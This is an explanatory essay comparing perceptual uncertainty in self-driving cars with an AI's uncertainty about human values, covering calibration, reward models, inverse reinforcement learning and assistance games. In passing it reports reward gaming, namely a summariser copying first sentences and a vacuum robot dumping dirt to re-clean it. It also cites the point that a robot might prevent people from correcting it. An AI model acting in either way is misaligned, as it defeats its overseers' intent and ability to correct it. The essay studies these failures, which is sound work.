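# Whether a model's uncertainty about human values should be treated like perceptual uncertainty

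## Two kinds of uncertainty and the tools made for the first

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that measures how uncertain a prediction is. Most of its methods were developed for questions of fact, such as how far away an object is, which disease a patient has, or whether a grey patch in an image is a person. Over the past decade, engineers have also built systems that predict what people want, and they have applied the same methods to those predictions. Whether the methods work for this purpose is disputed.

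Two examples show why one might treat a model's uncertainty about human values like uncertainty about what it perceives. In the first, a self-driving car's camera picks up an upright shape at the edge of the road at dusk, and the software assigns a 60% chance to a pedestrian and 40% to a signpost. In the second, a woman pastes the opening chapters of her novel into an AI assistant and asks for an opinion, and the assistant assigns a 60% chance to her wanting a blunt answer and 40% to her wanting a gentle one. Formally, the two states are identical, since each consists of two hypotheses whose probabilities sum to one. The car has *perceptual uncertainty*, which is doubt about a fact in the world that a sensor or predictor reports on. The assistant has *value uncertainty*, which is doubt about what a person or group of people wants.

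### The tools in the camera's case

Engineers divide perceptual uncertainty into two kinds by its source. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the learner doesn't know, and more data can in principle reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from variation in the outcomes themselves, so it remains even with more data of the same kind. Kendall and Gal (2017) brought the distinction into computer vision in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, and *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) applied it to a pedestrian detector.

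*A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) illustrates the difference with examples from driving. An object of a kind missing from the training set should produce high epistemic uncertainty. A distant object that returns only a few reflections to the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) should produce high aleatoric uncertainty, and so should a colour camera at night. More training images can reduce the uncertainty about the unfamiliar object, but more images of the same kind don't reduce the uncertainty caused by darkness. Engineers can still reduce aleatoric uncertainty by measuring something new, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out. The boundary is contested, and Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some epistemic uncertainty remains no matter how much of the usual data is collected,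 but the rough division is enough for now.

*Bayesian updating* is the rule for changing a probability when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

$P(H)$ is the *prior*, the probability before the evidence, and $P(H \mid E)$ is the *posterior*, the probability after it. Suppose that one upright shape in ten on this road is a pedestrian, and that the detector fires on 90% of pedestrians and on 5% of everything else. If it fires, the posterior is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%. If it fires again on an independent look, the posterior rises to 97%. Successive video frames are rarely independent, though, because a shadow that triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again a thirtieth of a second later. The posterior also depends heavily on the prior. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives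 the example of a virus test that is right 80% of the time and a disease that one person in a thousand has, where the posterior after a positive result is only 0.4%.

Updating also has a blind spot. It moves probability around among the hypotheses on the list and cannot add one. *Misspecification* is the case in which no hypothesis the learner considers is true. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 came close to it. A test vehicle running Uber's automated driving software hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such crashes in the United States, found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then switched its classification back and forth between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and never arrived at pedestrian. The designers had made no allowance for people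 crossing outside crosswalks. Each change of label also wiped the object's tracking history, so the software kept losing the evidence of where she was heading. (The labels came from radar and lidar rather than from a camera.)

An *ensemble* is a set of several models trained for one task, whose disagreement engineers read as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. In the usual recipe, as Valdenegro-Toro gives it, they train about five networks with the same design on the same data and vary only the random starting weights. Each network settles on a slightly different solution, and the ensemble's prediction is the average. Say the five give one shape pedestrian probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05. The average is 0.5. Now say that for another shape all five give exactly 0.5. The averages match, but a standard identity separates the cases. If $p_k$ is network $k$'s probability and $\bar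 p$ the average, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_k(p_k)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{mean}_k\,[\,p_k(1-p_k)\,]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

For the shape the networks disagree about, 0.25 = 0.145 + 0.105, and the first term, more than half the total, counts as ignorance. For the other shape, 0.25 = 0 + 0.25. The networks all give it even odds, so none of its uncertainty counts as ignorance, and on this reading more images of the same sort will not help.

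Nobody can check a single 60%. The shape is a pedestrian or it isn't, and either result fits. What engineers can check is a long run of such figures, and that is *calibration*: the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives the plain version, in which 30% of the cases that a model puts at 30% should turn out true. The common measure of failure is the *expected calibration error*, which Guo, Pleiss, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used as their main yardstick. Sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by stated probability, and compute

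$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{freq}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|,$$

where $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average stated probability in the bin and $\mathrm{freq}(B_m)$ is the share of its cases that turned out true. Here is an invented detector with 1,000 shapes behind it:

| Shapes in bin | Average stated chance of a pedestrian | Share that were pedestrians | Gap | Gap × share of all shapes |
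|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| **1,000** | | | | **ECE = 0.070** |

The stated chance of a pedestrian differs from the observed frequency by seven percentage points on average, and here it is always too high. A detector can have a low score and still be a poor detector. Software that gave every shape a 62% chance of being a pedestrian, the overall share in this table, would score a perfect zero and be useless to a driver. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews work in which Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated a detector for foggy streets. Its confidence then matched its results better, but it still located objects less well than in clear air.

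### Four conditions that the camera meets

The tools work as well as they do because of four features of the camera's situation.

1. There is a fixed fact. The shape was a pedestrian or a signpost before the software processed the image, and the processing does not change which.
2. Engineers can test the link from fact to evidence. They can stand a dummy at forty metres, in rain or at night, and count how often the detector fires.
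3. Someone can get a label later for checking. The car draws level with the shape, or a person goes through the recording afterwards.
4. The cost of an error comes on one fixed scale. If hitting a pedestrian is a thousand times as bad as stopping for a signpost, the car should brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 1 in 1,001.

The camera can still be unreliable. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that detectors for self-driving cars give miscalibrated uncertainty estimates in heavy rain or snow. But engineers know this because they could run the detectors in bad weather and compare the output with what was there. In Tempe, too, investigators could compare every label the software had produced with the true answer, down to the tenth of a second. People may argue for years over the thousand-to-one ratio, but whatever they settle on comes from outside the camera, and learning what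 the shape was doesn't change it.

Each condition is open to question when the uncertainty is about the novelist's wishes rather than the shape. She may have had a definite wish before she typed her request, or she may form one on reading the reply. It is unclear what experiment would show how her wish leads to her words. It is also unclear what would count as the label, which could be her thanks, her rating, or her view of the matter a year later. And since her wishes help to settle what counts as a bad outcome, there may be no fixed way to score outcomes while the software is uncertain about those wishes.

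### How machines learn about wants

Engineers usually model what people want by collecting their choices and fitting a function to them, rather than by writing it down. This builds on an idea older than computing, the *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, much like those of a temperature scale. A *reward function* is the utility function of a learning system and scores states, actions or answers.

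The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of its answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. This procedure is now one training stage among several. *C2* (2026) notes that developers now also base rewards on rubrics, written lists of what a good answer should contain.

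Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, on which the chance of preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$, given the request $x$, is the logistic function of their difference in reward:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If a blunt reply has reward 1.5 and a gentle one 0.5, the model predicts that people pick the blunt reply 73% of the time. With equal rewards it predicts an even split, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. Training infers the rewards from recorded choices. For each choice, the developers penalise the network by $-\log \sigma(r^{+} - r^{-})$, where $r^{+}$ is its score for the chosen answer and $r^{-}$ its score for the rejected one. The penalty is 0.31 if the network gave the chosen answer a 73% chance, and 1.31 if it gave it 27%. Reducing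 the average penalty over tens of thousands of comparisons moves the scores towards values that make the recorded choices most probable.

Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, and no number of comparisons can settle the zero point. This is a small failure of *identifiability*, the property that enough data of a given kind would single out one hypothesis. It is harmless for ranking answers, but it can make two reward models in an ensemble seem to disagree when they agree on every comparison and differ only by a constant. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, addresses this by adding a term to the training penalty that pulls rewards towards zero.

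The comparison also shows how directly engineers have applied the camera's tools to reward models. One of its methods trains several small networks on top of a single language model, takes the average of their scores as the reward and the spread as the uncertainty, and draws a band around the reward. It then computes expected calibration error with the formula above. Because the labels are recorded preferences, a reward model is well calibrated if the predictions it makes with 73% confidence match the recorded preference 73% of the time.

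*RewardUQ* is unusually clear about the standard assumption that one definite reward function underlies people's choices and all the randomness is in how they choose. Uncertainty about the reward is then epistemic by construction, because the mathematics assumes there is a fixed fact to learn. Textbooks are careful not to present this assumption as a claim about people. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the Bradley–Terry model "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic" and is best read as a local approximation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because people make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable people may differ.

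People who label data under time pressure may choose answers they don't actually want. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes a project in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries of articles. The model they trained copied out the articles' first sentences. Ziegler's team blamed hurried labellers, who had preferred copied summaries because their accuracy was quick to check.

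### What the doubt is about, and what a tool is for

"Uncertainty about human values" can refer to at least three things, and the novelist's request involves all of them. The assistant may be uncertain about what she wants. It may also be uncertain about what a group wants, such as all its users when its developers have to pick one default tone for everybody. The third kind is *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what is right or good, as distinct from what anyone wants. For example, if she is about to quit her job on the strength of these chapters, perhaps she ought to hear the blunt verdict even though she wants the gentle one.

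The three differ in practice, because a reward model trained on many people's choices still produces a single score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that this score depends on whom the developers sampled and on which model and training penalty they used, so it is not a neutral "human preference". The score may not describe any individual in the sample, and even a perfect forecast of what everyone would choose would not settle whether they would be right to choose it.

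The tools also differ in the job they do. A posterior or an ensemble *represents* doubt in a form that software can compute with. Other methods *reduce* it, as when the car takes another look, the assistant asks the woman which kind of answer she would like, or developers send people the comparisons on which an ensemble's members disagree most. Calibration tests *check* whether the stated doubt can be trusted. Some rules govern how to *act* under the doubt that remains, such as a braking threshold, a penalty on answers whose reward is uncertain, or a handover to a human.

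A system can do one job well and still fail at the next. In Tempe, Uber's software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for a full second because Uber had built in a delay to guard against false alarms. Better estimates at that moment would not have helped, because the fault was in the rule for acting on them. Reward models show a similar gap between representing and checking. Gleave and Irving found that an ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated even though the disagreement among its members was a poor guide to error.

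### Three positions

People who have thought about whether the tools carry over fall roughly into three camps. The first treats a person's wants as another hidden quantity, which a machine can infer from the person's words and choices much as it infers what stands at the roadside. The formal version is the *assistance game*, a model in which a machine and a human share the human's reward function, but only the human knows it. Its supporters hope that a machine built this way would show *deference*, meaning that it would let a human overrule it or switch it off. The second, more guarded camp accepts that there is a hidden quantity but warns that the tools work only if the machine's model of human behaviour is right. With a wrong model, more data may just make the machine more confident in a false answer. The third camp holds that some questions about values have no settled answer to infer.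 The novelist may not have made up her mind, or bluntness and gentleness may be *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either.

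## The view that what a person wants is one more hidden quantity

Decision theory uses probabilities to express how likely each outcome is and utilities to express how good it would be. Theorists traditionally let the decision-maker be uncertain about which outcome would occur but required the utilities to be fully specified. People who treat wants as one more hidden quantity see no reason for this asymmetry. On their view, a woman's taste in drinks is a fact about the world, like the contents of a cupboard. A machine can be uncertain about either, and the same mathematics should handle both.

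This idea predates today's AI models. In 1975 the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a theory of *adaptive utility*, in which a person starts out unsure how much she will like something, tries it, and revises her expected utility by Bayes' rule. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes early exploration as an investment in information. Someone new to a city who orders a different dish every night will eat some bad dinners, but she will learn sooner what to order for the rest of her stay.

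### Estimating a stranger's utilities

In Cyert and DeGroot's work, the person herself is uncertain about what she wants. When someone else advises her, the adviser is the one who is uncertain, and may have data on other people to start from. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, argued that software can treat a person's utility for an outcome like any other attribute in its model, as a random variable with a probability distribution.

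Their case was prenatal diagnosis, where pregnant women were deciding whether to test for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. Both available tests raised the risk of miscarriage. An outcome combined five attributes: which test the woman had, whether the fetus had the condition, whether she lost or ended the pregnancy, what she learned about the fetus, and whether she could have a successful pregnancy later. That makes 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers covered about ten an hour, so a full interview would have taken over six hours, and people's answers become inconsistent long before that.

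Chajewska and Koller addressed this by learning the distribution of utilities in the population and using it as the prior for each new woman. They modelled the population as a few groups. Within a group, each woman's utility function is a sum of smaller functions that depend on only some of the attributes, and the weights in that sum follow a bell curve particular to the group. The interview adds noise, and the software has only the noisy answers, so it has to estimate the groups, how the utility functions divide into smaller ones, and the bell curves together.

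Chajewska and Koller fitted the model to 51 women, out of 70, who had completed an interview about 22 outcomes. Models with three groups fitted better than those with one or two, which supports the idea that women differ in kind as well as in degree, but the researchers warned that 51 people were too few to reveal the true structure. Each woman had answered by two methods, and because these methods are known to give very different utilities, the researchers had to treat the answers as two separate databases. An engineer whose two rangefinders disagreed about the distance to a signpost could check it with a tape measure, but the researchers had no comparable way to check the women's utilities.

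A distribution over utilities also shows which question to ask next. The *value of information* of a question $q$ is the expected improvement in the decision from hearing the answer:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(q) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid q)\,\max_{d}\,\mathbb{E}[U(d) \mid a] \;-\; \max_{d}\,\mathbb{E}[U(d)],$$

where $a$ ranges over the possible answers and $d$ over the possible decisions. A question whose answer would never change the decision has a value of zero, however interesting the answer.

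In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000), the software finds the best strategy given the information it has so far and estimates how much the woman would lose if it stopped there. If the expected loss is above a set threshold, it asks the most valuable question, updates and repeats. With the looser of two thresholds, the software needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best). With the tighter one, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the average loss was at most 0.015. The usual approach had been to use one utility function for everybody, which had led to a recommendation that all women over 35 take a test. The researchers measured the loss against the utilities that the same 51 women had stated in their interviews, so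 they treated those statements as the truth.

### Behaviour as a sensor reading

Few people will sit through an interview about their utilities, but everyone behaves. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from someone's behaviour and works back to the reward function she is pursuing. In the Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, the machine has an explicit prior over reward functions and a model of a person who mostly picks good actions and sometimes slips:

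$$P(a \mid s, \theta) \propto e^{\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta)}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the *reward parameter*, which labels one possible reward function, and $Q(s,a;\theta)$ is how well things go under that function if she takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably she chooses well. At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows she gets closer to always taking the best action. With only two options, the formula becomes the logistic rule that engineers use for reward models. The machine multiplies the prior for each $\theta$ by the probability of everything it has watched her do to get a posterior over what she wants.

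*Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends this to reward functions that engineers write by hand. The machine treats the written function as evidence about the true one, given the environment the engineer had in mind. In a well-known textbook example, a vacuum robot rewarded for every bit of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. If the engineer had pictured only robots that couldn't dump dirt, "reward cleaning" and "reward a clean floor" would have looked equally good to her. A robot that reasons this way stays unsure which she meant and can ask her before dumping any dirt.

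*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using plain inverse reinforcement learning to build a helpful machine. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts her reward function will want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising *her* reward. Second, the method assumes that she acts as if nobody were watching, whereas someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee would show it where the spare beans are and explain what to do if the pot boils dry.

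Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, set out the approach as three principles for general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour, including what people say and choose. The second principle makes this a theory of uncertainty. It is also why supporters hope the machine will defer to people, a possibility they study in a small model called the off-switch game.

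### The assistance game and its reduction

The assistance game makes the principles precise. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, the game has a human $H$, a robot $R$ and the following parts:

- a set $S$ of world states, which both players can see;
- a set of actions for each player, $A^H$ and $A^R$;
- a rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ for the chance of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
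- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, of which one, $\theta$, holds throughout the game and only the human observes it;
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, whose value both players receive;
- a starting distribution $P_0(s, \theta)$, which both players know, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The players try to maximise the same quantity, the expected sum of discounted rewards, but the robot doesn't know what the reward function is.

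Suppose the human's way of acting is fixed and the robot has a correct description of it, a policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ that gives the chance of each action in each state for each thing she might want. The game then becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the standard model of a single decision-maker acting in a world it can only partly see. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to Rohin Shah and colleagues. The reduction takes four steps.

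1. Put the reward parameter into the state. The state of the new problem is the pair $(s, \theta)$, and the robot sees only the first half.
2. Make the human part of the environment. When the robot takes action $a^R$, the world moves to $s'$ with probability $\sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s,\theta)\,T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, and $\theta$ stays as it was.
3. Treat her actions as observations. If the robot's current probability for $\theta$ is $b(\theta)$ and it sees her do $a^H$, the new probability is $b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$.
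4. Score each action by its average reward, $\sum_\theta b(\theta) \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s,\theta)\,R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, plus whatever the action does for later rewards.

The third step is Bayes' rule, and her policy has the same place in it as the pedestrian detector's firing rates. Nothing stops an engineer from adding physical facts that the robot can't see. Let $w$ be the unknown location of a cup and $o$ an image from the robot's camera. If her action doesn't depend on where the cup is, the update becomes

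$$b'(w, \theta) \;\propto\; b(w, \theta)\; P(o \mid w)\; \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

The cup and the woman's wishes are now two coordinates of one hidden state. The evidence about one comes from a camera and the evidence about the other from a person, but an algorithm for solving such problems handles both the same way. This is the main formal argument for treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike.

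The robot can also gain from taking into account uncertainty that it can't yet reduce. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied games in which the human reveals the true reward only later. They proved that the best policy until then trades off the average reward over everything she might want against the robot's ability to serve a wide range of wants once it knows. This gives a cleaning robot a reason not to break a vase that someone might turn out to care about. They add that a robot might keep its own options open by preventing people from correcting it.

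### Tea, coffee and a cup

A household robot is about to make the novelist a drink. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting tea and 0.4 to her wanting coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Asking her subtracts 0.1 from that value, because it interrupts her. She sometimes replies without listening, so her answers are right 90% of the time.

If the robot doesn't ask, it makes tea and expects 0.6. If it asks, she says "tea" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the posterior for tea is 0.54/0.58, or 0.93. She says "coffee" with probability 0.42, and the posterior for coffee is 0.36/0.42, or 0.86. Following her answer yields 0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.86 = 0.9. Subtracting 0.1 for asking the question leaves 0.8, which is more than 0.6, so the robot should ask.

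Now suppose the robot knows which drink she wants but not which cupboard her cup is in. Opening the right cupboard is worth 1, and opening the wrong one is worth 0. The robot can move its camera for a better look, which subtracts 0.1 from that value.

| | What does she want? | Where is the cup? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | tea or coffee | left or right cupboard |
| Prior | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
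| Evidence | her answer, right 90% of the time | an image, right 90% of the time |
| Posterior if it favours the first | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Posterior if it favours the second | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Value of acting at once | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value of getting evidence first | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two columns contain the same numbers, and they still match when the example is extended. Evidence that is right with probability $r$ (for any $r$ above 0.6) raises the expected value from 0.6 to $r$. If asking the woman or moving the camera subtracts 0.1 from that value, it is worthwhile only when $r$ is above 0.7. The robot asks once and then acts, because after "tea" another answer of the same quality couldn't change its choice, and after "coffee" another answer would add only about 0.04, less than the 0.1 that asking subtracts.

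If the robot is uncertain about both the drink and the cup, and succeeds only if it gets both right, guessing is worth 0.36. Resolving either uncertainty raises that to 0.44, and resolving both raises it to 0.61. The value of asking her what she wants therefore depends partly on whether the robot can find the cup. Handling both kinds of uncertainty in one calculation lets the robot account for this, while a designer who handled them separately would have to add the connection by hand.

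Laidlaw and colleagues think today's standard training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, lacks this. It rewards single replies that people rate highly, which they argue discourages an assistant from asking clarifying questions or hedging. Training a model to please the novelist immediately does little to encourage it to find out whether she wanted bluntness.

### People who teach

So far the human's policy has been fixed, as if she were a piece of equipment. But she knows that the robot is learning from her and can act in ways that help it understand her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show the benefit.

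The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over $\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that $\theta$ is below a half, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot learns that she cares about both and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

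Two staples bring the human $2(1-\theta) + 90(1-\theta)$ in all, and one of each brings 51. A human who takes the robot into account therefore makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while one who acts as if alone does so only when $\theta$ is exactly a half. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this on a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. Demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than demonstrations that collected as much reward as possible. The humans were simulated too, so the experiment measures the benefit of good teaching but not whether people teach that well.

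Teaching makes the mathematics harder. The robot's interpretation of an action now depends on why the human chose it, and the human chose it with the robot's interpretation in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies is still equivalent to a problem for one decision-maker, with $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states, and that the robot's posterior over $\theta$ is all it needs to remember about the past. But that decision-maker has to choose a rule telling the human what to do for each $\theta$, and there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ such rules, as *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out. With five actions, there are 625 rules for four possible rewards and nearly ten million for ten.

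*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which most of this work is unnecessary. In its example, a human and a robot are building one of two four-block shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human moves next, then the robot.

The first case is a robot that models the human as working alone. Someone who wants shape A must place her block at the side, while someone who wants shape B can start with either block and so starts at the side half the time. If the robot's prior for A is $b$, seeing a block at the side raises it to only $2b/(1+b)$. With a prior of 0.2, the posterior is 0.33, so the robot adds a block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot assigns B a probability of 1. She therefore cannot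 get A whenever the robot's prior for it is below a third.

One more round of reasoning fixes this. A human who wants B and knows how that robot reasons would put her block on top, because the robot can't misread that move. A robot that works this out will read a block at the side as a signal for A. As the human's assumed rationality increases, the robot's posterior for A goes to 1, whatever the prior was. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one such round gives the best possible play whenever each goal has its own signalling action and signalling carries no penalty. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side.

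The comparison with the camera supports the view here, because a person, unlike a signpost, can deliberately make herself easier to read. But the result depends on the human reasoning as the robot expects. A builder who wants B and absent-mindedly starts at the side will get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers raised this worry, and reply that their robot at least gives people more control over what it does. They checked the theory by calculation on the block example, without human participants.

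### From small games to Minecraft

For years the standard objection to assistance games was that nobody could solve one of realistic size. Earlier studies had used fewer than twenty possible goals, in small grid worlds where people wanted lemons or gemstones. Laidlaw and colleagues used a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, based on the block-building game Minecraft. A human and an assistant share a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and only the human can see the plan of the house to build. Both gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose one for each incorrect placement or removal.

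They first tried PPO, a popular general-purpose learning algorithm that adjusts the assistant's behaviour directly in response to reward. This failed because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out what the human wants from deciding what to do. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next, and also suggests actions. A search procedure uses those predictions to try out sequences of actions, and scores each sequence by its average reward over the houses the human might have in mind. This approximates the fourth step of the reduction.

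In simulation, a model of a human builder needed 245 actions per house when working alone. It needed 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26% of the house itself. Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people, who each built one house five times. The first time was for practice. The other four were alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the participants rated the imitating assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke a block in a wall that it had built too high, it removed the other extra blocks without further instruction.

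This answers the objection about size, at least for this kind of game. It is weaker evidence that human wants resemble the hidden facts estimated from camera data, because the experiment gave the wants that form. The researchers drew each house from a collection and showed it to the participant as a transparent blueprint. The goal was therefore fixed before the first move, the experimenters could check every block against it, and the penalty for a misplaced block was always one point. These are three of the four conditions that make the tools for camera data work, and the experiment's design guaranteed them.

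The fourth, a tested link from the hidden fact to the evidence, took work to establish. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how people build. The two that assumed people act nearly optimally for their goal were by far the worst at predicting real players, and built houses much faster than people do. Models trained to copy recorded play predicted people well but built too slowly. They chose a mixture of copying and planning, which predicted players well and built at close to human speed.

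Other recent work gives guarantees where AssistanceZero gives measurements. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, consider a human and an assistant who start without a common language and play many rounds. In each round the human has some preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. The measure of success after $T$ rounds is *regret*, the gap between what the pair earned and what they could have earned with the best fixed pair of policies, or in this case a set fraction $\alpha$ of it:

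$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\bigl(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}\bigr) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\bigl(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}\bigr).$$

With ten possible preferences and ten actions on each side, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of policies, too many to try. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this search by treating the assistant's policy as a vocabulary that pairs each human action with one response. In each round, the human picks the entry that suits her best. Adding an entry never hurts, but it helps less as the vocabulary grows. Known methods for maximising quantities with such diminishing returns achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

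The resulting algorithms are efficient, and their regret relative to that 63% grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Halving the bound on that average takes roughly sixteen times as many rounds. If the two players agree on a code beforehand, the regret bound improves to about $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average takes roughly four times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

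The guarantee covers the pair, so the human must also follow an algorithm, and hers is more complicated than the assistant's. In that setup, the assistant sees the true reward after every round. A camera engineer gets similar feedback when the car reaches the shape, but an assistant that has just commented on a novel gets, at best, the novelist's reaction.

### What the view assumes

The view doesn't require the woman to be able to state her reward function, or the machine ever to become certain of it. The parameter $\theta$ needn't be simple either. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a programming assistant it could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. It could also be a taste for tea in the morning and coffee after lunch. If the novelist's behaviour depends on her mood, a modeller can treat the mood as another hidden variable. Supporters can also point out that perception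 rests on assumptions, and that a bad model of the camera misleads a car just as a bad model of people misleads an assistant.

Still, the results depend on the true $\theta$ being among the possibilities that the machine considers, and on $\pi_H$ describing the person correctly. The tea example assumed the 90% without evidence. It also valued the right drink at 1 whichever drink it was, though nothing in the woman's behaviour determined that scale. If coffee had been worth 2 to a coffee drinker, the robot would still have done best to ask, but without asking it would have made coffee (worth 0.8 on average) instead of tea (0.6).

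The reward parameter must also stay fixed, or at least not change in response to the machine. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow the human's preference to change in every round, provided that the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. They prove that there are fundamental limits on learning if an adversary can choose each new preference based on earlier rounds. The guarantee doesn't cover an assistant whose advice shapes the novelist's taste, even though the novelist isn't an adversary.

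Finally, the human has to know $\theta$. Cyert and DeGroot's diner is still finding out what she likes, so she couldn't play the human's part in the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised a version in which a robot helps someone choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs she is still learning. They did so because the usual methods, which infer preferences from choices, can fail when the person doesn't yet know what she wants.

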